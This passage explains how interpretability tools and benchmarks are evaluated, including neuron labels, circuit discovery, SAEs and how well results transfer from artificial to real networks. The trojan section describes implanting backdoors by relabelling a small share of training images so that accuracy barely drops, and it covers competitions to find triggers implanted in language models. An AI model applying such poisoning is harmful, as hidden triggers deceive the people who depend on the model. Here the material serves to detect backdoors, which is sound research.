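| 500 output tokens of GPT-2 XL | 0.999 | – |

The first setting is too easy to be informative. Most of the wrong names are badly wrong, such as "toaster" for a goldfish neuron, and nearly all the scoring methods did well. The broader categories make the test harder because "dog" is now a possible label for a terrier neuron.

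The imaginary "pets" neuron from the first section, which fires on two dogs and a cat but not on three other animals, shows what goes wrong. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the label, and precision is the share of the fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do either:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
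|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When Oikarinen and colleagues added the broader ImageNet categories, recall's score in the ranking test fell from 0.999 to 0.083. Only five of the 18 scoring methods they compared, including correlation and IoU, reliably penalised both labels that were too broad and those that were too narrow.

The right-hand column of the earlier table is closer to how researchers test labels for hidden units. No dataset records which passages count as legal language, so another model has to classify them. With the broader categories included, using that model's classifications lowered correlation's score from 0.940 to 0.703, even though the neurons and their correct names were the same.

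The low score for linear probes may be partly because some of the probes do not detect the properties they are named after, in which case a good scoring method should rate those names poorly. The probes were right about 89.8% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the concept neurons. If a property appears in 10% of the pictures, a probe that never fires is right 90% of the time.

In every setting, the methods only had to rank names from a fixed list. A tool that writes its own labels has a harder task, because it is not given a list that includes the right answer.

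### What a class name leaves out

Output neurons differ from the hidden features that researchers usually want to label, because training pushes an output neuron to match a given name, such as "goldfish". The designers also chose to make each output neuron a separate unit, so researchers don't need an SAE to find it.

Even an output neuron's name is exactly right only about the neuron's effect. The classifier outputs "goldfish" when the "goldfish" neuron has the highest activation, but the name describes what activates the neuron only approximately. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with categories of food. A neuron named after a dish may therefore respond partly to a fork beside the dish.

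Shaham and colleagues trained a network to recognise four breeds of dog, using pictures in which each breed tended to appear against a particular type of background. Its accuracy was only 73% on pictures that broke this pattern. The output neurons were named after breeds, but they evidently responded to backgrounds too.

A function name can mislead in the same way. Suppose `read_config` also creates a new configuration file when it can't find one. The name describes the function's purpose correctly, but someone relying on it wouldn't expect a write to disk. A reader can find the extra behaviour in the source code, but there is no such record for the breed neurons. If the network had mostly seen one breed on beaches, a tool might label that breed's neuron "this breed, or a beach". The label could be more accurate than the breed's name and still score worse in a test that used the name as the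 correct answer.

### Triggers implanted during training

Researchers can fill part of this gap by giving a network an extra response on purpose. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the input. Casper and colleagues implanted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier, with triggers that people can easily recognise. These are four of them:

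| Trigger | Pictures it works on | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A smiley emoji pasted into the picture | Any | Bullfrog |
| A strawberry pasted into the picture | Red wolves | Goose |
| The texture of elephant skin applied to the whole picture | Any | Ice cream |
| A fork that is already in the picture | Any | Cicada |

To implant a trojan with a pasted or texture trigger, the researchers added the trigger to about one training picture in 3,000 and changed the picture's label to the wrong answer. For natural objects such as forks, they relabelled about one picture in 1,500 without altering it. After further training, the pasted and texture triggers worked on at least 80% of the relevant pictures, and all but one of the natural triggers worked on at least 40%. The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal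 the trojans.

Casper and colleagues then tried nine methods that generate or select images to show what makes a network give a certain answer. For each trojan, they showed people ten images from one method and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time overall, and none worked reliably for the texture triggers. People did best with the images from all nine methods together. The paper reports the share of correct answers for each trojan, not how many trojans people found.

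Casper and colleagues implanted four more trojans and kept their triggers secret as a challenge to other researchers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants set a new record on the benchmark, but helping people identify trojans reliably was still difficult.

With a trojan, the experimenter knows a cause and its effect, but not which units connect them. Training determines how the network detects a fork and how this leads to the answer "cicada". The network might use one neuron, a direction spread over many neurons, or features it had already learned for kitchen scenes. A trojan therefore can't show whether a particular hidden neuron deserves the label "fork". One of the methods showed people what activated the ten hidden neurons that contributed most to the wrong answer. This helped less than showing them what activated the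 output neuron.

The trojan does supply a better label for that output neuron. Before the extra training, its known label was "cicada". Afterwards, an accurate label must also mention forks. A tester could check whether a labelling tool finds both. A tool that reports only "cicada" would have missed the kind of unexpected response that a category name leaves out.

Even then, the implanted trigger may not be the only unexpected cause. In a 2023 competition on language models, entrants knew which harmful outputs the organisers had implanted and had to find the phrases that triggered them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best method found inputs that produced the right output 98.7% of the time, but those inputs scored only 0.167 for similarity to the implanted phrases, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. Many other inputs had the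 same effect, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes these unintended triggers as difficult to distinguish from the intended ones. An entrant who found a real trigger unknown to the organisers would have got little credit for it on the similarity score.

Trojans may also be easier to find than ordinary faults. Casper and colleagues note that implanting a trojan usually creates a strong link between the trigger and the answer, whereas a network may have learned ordinary faults from much weaker patterns.

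Shaham and colleagues used the network that confused breeds with backgrounds to test MAIA's judgements about hidden units without having correct labels for them. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the last hidden layer and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only these neurons was right on 83.7% of the pictures that broke the link between breed and background, compared with 75.7% for one that used 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. This is good evidence that MAIA's judgements about the neurons were useful, but it doesn't show that any particular description was correct.

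### Language models trained with labelled concepts

Until recently, concept neurons existed mainly in small models for narrow tasks such as identifying birds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned more than 33,000 labelled concepts during training.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so a new one was made by extracting hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents and merging them into 33,000 concepts. An annotator, a separate model trained to mark which concepts appear in a passage, then labeled over a trillion tokens of text.

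Steerling's concept module sits between the main transformer and the output layer. It represents each concept as a direction, and adds the directions together to form the vector h that the output layer reads. It also has an unlabelled part for information that the concepts don't cover, and a remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of a possible next token y splits exactly into three parts, in simplified form:

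h · W_y = h_known · W_y + h_unknown · W_y + r · W_y

Here W_y is the output layer's vector for the token, and r is the remainder. The known part splits further into a contribution from each labelled concept, so a tester can calculate how much each one raised or lowered the token's score.

This allows a test much like stripping a binary. The tester could hide the 33,000 names, run a labelling tool on the units, and compare its labels with the originals. The units belong to a working language model, their subjects are far more varied than RASP variables, and somebody fixed the names before training. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

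The names are still less certain than debug symbols. A compiler records which function is named `read_config`, but Steerling only learns to match the annotator's labels, and the annotator can be wrong. Madsen and colleagues found that larger models predict the concepts more accurately and align them better with their labels, which implies that the match isn't perfect. The annotator also labels whole passages, so marking one as legal language doesn't specify which words should activate the concept. A tester would therefore need to check each unit's behaviour before treating its name as the right answer.

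These units also share the main limitation of output neurons. Training pushed them towards their names, so they may be easier to label than features that a network develops without such pressure. Madsen and colleagues also designed the training to keep the labelled concepts separate from the rest of the model's representations, so the units would be easier to find than in an ordinary network. The concept module comes after the main transformer and has only 4% of Steerling's parameters. The features inside the transformer's own layers have no names, so a tool's descriptions of them can't be checked against the 33,000 labels.

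## Whether results on artificial networks hold for ordinary ones

To judge whether a tool works on a language model's unnamed features, researchers have to argue from cases where they know the answer.

The usual argument is that a method that fails on an artificial network will probably fail on an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that InterpBench's networks are very small and that each runs a single algorithm. They still call the benchmark a "worst-case analysis", because they expect a method that can't find the right circuit in such a simple network to fail on a large language model too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "lower-bound test" for the same reason. SAEs are designed for activations that are sums of feature directions, which is exactly how the benchmark makes its activations, so a type of SAE that fails there is very unlikely to work on a language model.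 They also call the benchmark a "best-case scenario" for SAEs, which is perhaps the clearest name for it.

This argument depends on the unstated premise that the artificial case is at least as easy as the ordinary one in every respect that matters to the method. A simple case isn't always easy. The function-naming system Epitome, for example, scored lower on unoptimised programs than on optimised ones, although unoptimised code is closer to the source. The premise can also be true for one method and false for another on the same network.

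### Small gradients in InterpBench

On InterpBench's 16 main networks, EAP did much worse than ACDC. ACDC tests each edge by running the network, while EAP estimates the edge's effect from a gradient, the rate at which the loss L changes when an activation changes very slightly:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original input and a′ is its replacement from another input.

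Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% on both of their accuracy measures. Small gradients could make EAP greatly underestimate the effect of an activation. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and m is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. The loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At m = 10, the network gives the right answer a probability of almost 1, and the gradient with respect to m is only −0.000045. Suppose that replacing one activation moves m from 10 to −10, which reverses the answer. The loss rises by 10, but the rise estimated from the gradient is 20 × 0.000045, or about 0.0009.

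EAP-IG avoids this error by averaging gradients. At ten evenly spaced values of m from 9 to −9, the average gradient is −0.5, which gives the correct estimate of 20 × 0.5 = 10. This fits the benchmark results, in which EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC.

If small gradients caused EAP's poor score, the score is not evidence that EAP would do poorly on ordinary language models. The gradients would be small because the way Gupta and colleagues trained the networks made their predictions nearly certain. A language model rarely assigns such a high probability to one token, because many different tokens could come next.

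Small gradients can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark score depends only on how a method ranks the edges, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor wouldn't change the score. The ranking gets worse only if some gradients shrink more than others. Edge SP also relies on gradients, which it uses to train its mask, yet it came close to ACDC.

A later study allows a comparison with ordinary networks. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues ran four of the methods on ten networks that Gupta and colleagues had added to InterpBench after their main tests. They also ran them on four tasks in language models that nobody had trained to follow a known circuit. For each circuit a method found, they measured how often its answers agreed with those of the full network:

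| Method | InterpBench (average of ten networks) | Right name (IOI) | Later year | Python documentation | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 86.7% | 90.5% | 95.8% | 27.9% | 84.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 34.5% | 83.0% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% | 36.0% | 85.5% |
| Edge SP | 98.2% | 85.6% | 99.8% | 37.2% | 33.1% |

EAP did worse than ACDC on all four language-model tasks, so its weakness is not just a product of InterpBench's training. The gaps were modest, between 1 and 8 percentage points. EAP's low average on InterpBench comes mainly from two networks, where its circuits agreed with the full network 26% and 59% of the time, compared with above 95% on the other eight.

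Edge SP had the second-best average on InterpBench. On the language models, it came first on two tasks and last on the other two. Its InterpBench average was a very poor guide to its performance on acronyms, where it came last.

### Why a success shows less than a failure

Suppose the premise is true, so that every method that works on ordinary networks also passes the artificial test. A failure then rules a method out. For a method that passes, the probability that it works on ordinary networks is

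P(works | passes) = P(works) / P(passes)

Suppose 20% of methods work on ordinary networks, and all of those pass a test on artificial ones. If 80% of all methods pass, a pass raises the probability that a method works from 20% to only 25%. If 25% pass, the probability rises to 80%. The perfect scores that O'Neill and Bui's method got on four simple Tracr models are therefore weak evidence. Exact recovery of SynthSAEBench's planted features by a type of SAE would be stronger evidence, because that test is much harder to pass.

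A method may also succeed because of a property that only artificial networks have. In an InterpBench network, a component either belongs to the single circuit or has little effect on the answer, so a method that only separated active components from inactive ones could do well. The same method could fail on a language model, where a component outside the circuit for one task may be active in another.

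Chanin tested two SAE scores, SCR and TPP, on planted features and on a language model. On planted features, with 500 latents removed, SCR tended to rank SAEs in the wrong order, while TPP did much better when judged by matched cosine similarity. Chanin then trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, both scores tended to fall as the SAEs' reconstruction improved.

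SCR failed on planted features and again on the language model. TPP appeared to succeed on planted features, but that success did not carry over to the language model. TPP's correlation of −0.49 with firing F1, one of the two measures of recovery, was a warning that someone checking only the other measure, cosine similarity, would have missed.

### How InterpBench compares with ordinary training

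Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how realistic their networks are. For the `frac_prevs` task, they compared a Tracr transformer, one of their own, and one they call "natural", which they trained only to give the right answers.

One comparison measured how far each artificial network's weight distribution was from the natural network's, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for Tracr's weights and 0.16 for the InterpBench network's. Tracr's higher divergence isn't surprising, since most of its weights are zero.

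A histogram shows how many weights there are of each size, but not where they are. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would ruin the network but leave the histogram unchanged. So the result shows that InterpBench's networks lack an obvious oddity of Tracr's, but not that they organise their computation in an ordinary way.

For the other comparison, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at a series of thresholds, replaced the activations of the components it rejected with their average values, and recorded the network's accuracy each time. They correlated these accuracies with the natural network's. Over five tasks, the average correlation was 0.57 for Tracr's networks and 0.80 for networks trained with their method.

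Networks trained without the strictness loss did slightly better, at 0.86. Preventing unused components from affecting the answer may make a network a little less natural, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small for a firm conclusion.

Two networks' accuracies can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. If one network's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% and another's falls from 50% to 10%, by the same amount at each step, the correlation is perfect. Even two networks with little in common would probably show some correlation, because accuracy usually falls as more components stop working.

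A more basic limit of both comparisons is that the natural networks are tiny transformers that learned the same small tasks. The measurements suggest that training a network to follow a known circuit leaves only slight traces, but they don't compare such a network with a language model.

Gupta and colleagues' data allow a comparison between an InterpBench network and GPT-2 small on one task, completing a sentence with the right name. Replacing the activation of a typical component in the known circuit changed the InterpBench network's answer 99% of the time, compared with 1.4% for GPT-2 small. Part of this gap may arise because each step of the InterpBench circuit occupies a whole layer. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or contain more redundancy.

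Redundancy would make GPT-2 harder to analyze with any method that tests components one at a time. If three heads can do the same job, removing one may change almost nothing, and a tester might then reject a correct label for that head. Strict training discourages redundancy, so a tool's success on InterpBench doesn't show that the tool can handle it.

ACDC found circuits more accurately in most of Tracr's networks than in the trained ones, so networks seem to get harder to analyze as they become more realistic, at least for ACDC. This supports the idea that if ACDC fails on InterpBench, it would also fail on a language model.

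### How SynthSAEBench compares with a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose some of SynthSAEBench's properties by comparing them with real models. The planted activations have an average length of 28, similar to those in one layer of the small language model Pythia-160m. The researchers also estimate that the planted features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma 2 2B.

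The second estimate comes from geometry. If N directions are random in a space of D dimensions, a feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour grows roughly in proportion to

√(ln N / D)

For SynthSAEBench, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this is √(9.7/768) = 0.112. For a billion features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it is √(20.7/2,304) = 0.095, which is reasonably close.

Nobody knows whether Gemma has a billion features, but the estimate depends on the logarithm of that number, so a hundred times as many would raise it only to 0.105. The assumption that features point in random directions is more doubtful. A network might place related features close together, and then the features an SAE is most likely to confuse would overlap the most.

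The formula also implies a weakness in the lower-bound argument. Large language models have more dimensions than Gemma 2 2B, so random features would overlap less in them than in SynthSAEBench. The benchmark is harder in this respect, and an SAE that fails on it because of overlap might do better on a large model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main evidence of realism is that SynthSAEBench reproduces five things researchers have seen when they train SAEs on language models:

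- Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of latent quality, although their reconstruction is poor.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction but poor latent quality.
- SAE latents are worse than ordinary trained probes at detecting features.
- When more latents are active, an SAE catches more of a feature's firings but also gives more false alarms.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.

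The paper concludes that results on the benchmark transfer to language models. Five matches between the two are better evidence than one, but some would probably appear with almost any data. For example, a probe has an advantage over an SAE because it learns from the correct answers. Similarly, one would expect fewer missed firings and more false alarms when more latents fire. These matches may reflect how SAEs work more than how closely the planted activations resemble real ones.

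Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether their results depended on the benchmark's settings by varying how strongly features were correlated, how often they fired, how much their strengths varied and how deep the family trees were. The contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs persisted throughout, which is reassuring for anyone choosing between the two. But if the same pattern appears in every version, finding it in a language model can't show which version is realistic.

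The settings did affect which type came first in one case, where standard SAEs had the best matched cosine similarity when firing strengths varied a great deal. To know whether this result applies to a language model, researchers would need to know how much its features vary in strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they can't base such settings on real models, because nobody knows those models' true features.

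Every version of the benchmark also assumes that a feature is a single direction. Both benchmark papers cite 2024 work in which Engels and colleagues argue that some features in language models have more than one dimension. If a network represented the months as 12 points evenly spaced around a circle, a latent that pointed at January would have an activation of 1 for January, 0.87 for December and February, and 0.5 for November and March. A tool given only the strongest examples would label it "January" and miss the other four months.

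That label describes one point on the circle reasonably well, but the network's feature is the whole circle, which lies in a plane. An SAE could recover every planted direction in SynthSAEBench and still split this feature into pieces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such features to their framework, though they expect SAEs to be hard to evaluate on them. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model.

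### One test on both kinds of network

Geng and colleagues' main experiment used the same procedure on artificial and ordinary networks, which gives a more direct comparison. They wanted to know whether faithfulness, the usual score for a proposed circuit, can rank two circuits in the wrong order. The experiment had five steps:

1. Take a known circuit from InterpBench, or one that people have found in a language model.
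2. Make altered versions by swapping some of its edges for the same number from outside. The swaps ranged from a single edge to 75% of the circuit.
3. Run each version on 100 prompts, with every edge outside it carrying values from a different prompt. Faithfulness measures how close the output probabilities stay to those of the full network.
4. Run each version in the same way on 100 new prompts, and count how often it gives the full network's answer.
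5. Compare the versions in pairs, and count the pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

For the acronym task, they swapped whole attention heads instead of edges. For the task of choosing a later year, in step 4 they counted valid answers instead of answers that matched the full network's.

The two circuits in each pair were the same size, so neither had an advantage from keeping more of the network. Geng and colleagues made the altered circuits without a discovery method, so any misranking had to come from the score.

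The worse circuit had the better score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs on InterpBench, and in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the language models. These ranges overlap, but eight of the ten InterpBench networks had lower rates than any of the four language-model tasks. The median rate was about 2% on InterpBench and 6% on the language models. The 16.3% came from one network, which rescales how often each token occurs.

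Many of these errors were small. In the typical misranked pair, the circuit with the better score agreed with the full network less often by 1 percentage point on the language models and by half a point on InterpBench. Some mismatch is expected, because a tiny change in probabilities can reverse a close decision. But in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs from the language models, the difference in agreement was at least 5 points.

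Faithfulness became much less reliable when Geng and colleagues set the outside edges to zero in step 3. On the task of choosing a later year, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. Zeros gave the highest rate on all ten InterpBench networks and on three of the four language-model tasks. The comparison is slightly biased against zeros, because step 4 always used values from other prompts. Still, someone who had tested only InterpBench would have had a useful warning about ordinary models.

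The errors also seem to have the same cause in both kinds of network. The edges inside a circuit depend on signals from outside it, and replacing those signals can disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs of circuits, 50 from InterpBench and 50 from language models, and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair, and if a set corrected the ranking, they checked it on new prompts. They succeeded for 47 of the InterpBench pairs and 49 of the language model pairs. This is better evidence of a shared problem than similar error rates would be, since similar rates could have different causes.

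The agreement broke down for circuits that discovery methods had found. These are the shares of misranked pairs when the outside edges carried values from other prompts:

| Method that found the circuits | InterpBench | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Edge SP | 16.2% | 13.2% |

EAP-IG had the lowest rate on InterpBench and the highest on the language models, and the reverse was true of Edge SP. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.8. Four methods are too few to establish that the order generally reverses, but these results don't support the idea that it stays the same.

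InterpBench may have been too easy for EAP-IG. On seven of the ten networks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the full network on every answer. Two circuits with equal results can't count as misranked, so the 2.5% doesn't show that faithfulness is a better measure of EAP-IG's circuits.

The results on InterpBench correctly showed that the score has a flaw, but they understated how often it affects language models and were misleading about which methods it affects most. The experiment also leaves open whether faithfulness can identify the true mechanism, because Geng and colleagues judged which circuit was better by its answers, even on InterpBench, where the correct circuit is available. They acknowledge that a circuit can give the right answers without being the one the network uses.

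This matters when checking InterpBench's rankings against results from language models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues for comparing interpretability methods, found that attribution methods, such as EAP, and methods that train a mask did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB that ranked entries by faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. If such a ranking disagreed with one from InterpBench, the artificial networks or the faithfulness score could be at fault.

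### Ranking labelling tools on both kinds of unit

These comparisons concern circuits and SAEs, and the results may not apply to tools that write labels. A more direct experiment would be to run several labelling tools on artificial units and on real units whose concepts are known, then check whether the tools rank in the same order on both.

Image models would be a convenient place to start. Shaham and colleagues' synthetic neurons and the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier both respond to pictures, so the same tools could label both. The experimenter would give each tool the same number of pictures, hide the known names, and have the same judges compare the tools' labels with those names. A rank correlation near 1 between the tools' scores on the two sets would mean that the tools ranked in nearly the same order on the artificial neurons as on the real ones.

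The experiment would need more than a few tools. Two rankings of three tools match exactly by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five tools. The tools should also differ substantially. When Chanin ranked four very different SAEs by various scores, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for four similar SAEs. Small differences between labelling tools could be just as hard to reproduce, even if the artificial units were perfectly realistic.

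Tests on compiled programs suggest that rankings of labeling tools on artificial networks may only partly hold on ordinary ones. In Benoit and colleagues' comparison of function-naming tools, BLens came first however they divided the data, but the order of the other three tools changed. Even if the order stayed the same, every tool could become less accurate, as most naming tools do on unfamiliar code. The order helps someone choose a tool, but anyone relying on a particular label also needs to know how often the tool is right.

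Researchers already compare labels on ordinary neurons, using substitutes for the known answer. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a test in which an image generator draws pictures for every candidate label. If a(k) is the neuron's average activation on pictures for label k, the label's score is

(a(k) − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

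Suppose the averages are 0.1 for "car", 1.3 for "dog" and 1.6 for "dog on a leash". The label "dog" then scores 1.2/1.5 = 0.8.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a similar measure and adds two others. One measures how well the neuron's activation separates pictures generated for the label from unrelated pictures. The other correlates the neuron's activations on real pictures with another model's estimate of how strongly the concept is present.

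All three measures depend on another model's output. If the image generator often draws dogs on leashes, "dog" could get a high score for a neuron that doesn't respond to dogs without leashes. An experimenter could try the same measures on Shaham and colleagues' synthetic neurons, some of which respond to such combinations, and see whether the tool with the best score also gives the most accurate labels. If it does, its scores on ordinary neurons would deserve more trust.

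The real neurons in such an experiment would still not be typical, because the output neurons were trained to match their names. The bird model's concept neurons would be a useful third group because they come before the output. If the tools ranked in the same order on all three groups, it would be reasonable to expect a similar order on hidden neurons. If the ranking changed even between synthetic and output neurons, a ranking from synthetic neurons would be a poor guide to hidden ones.
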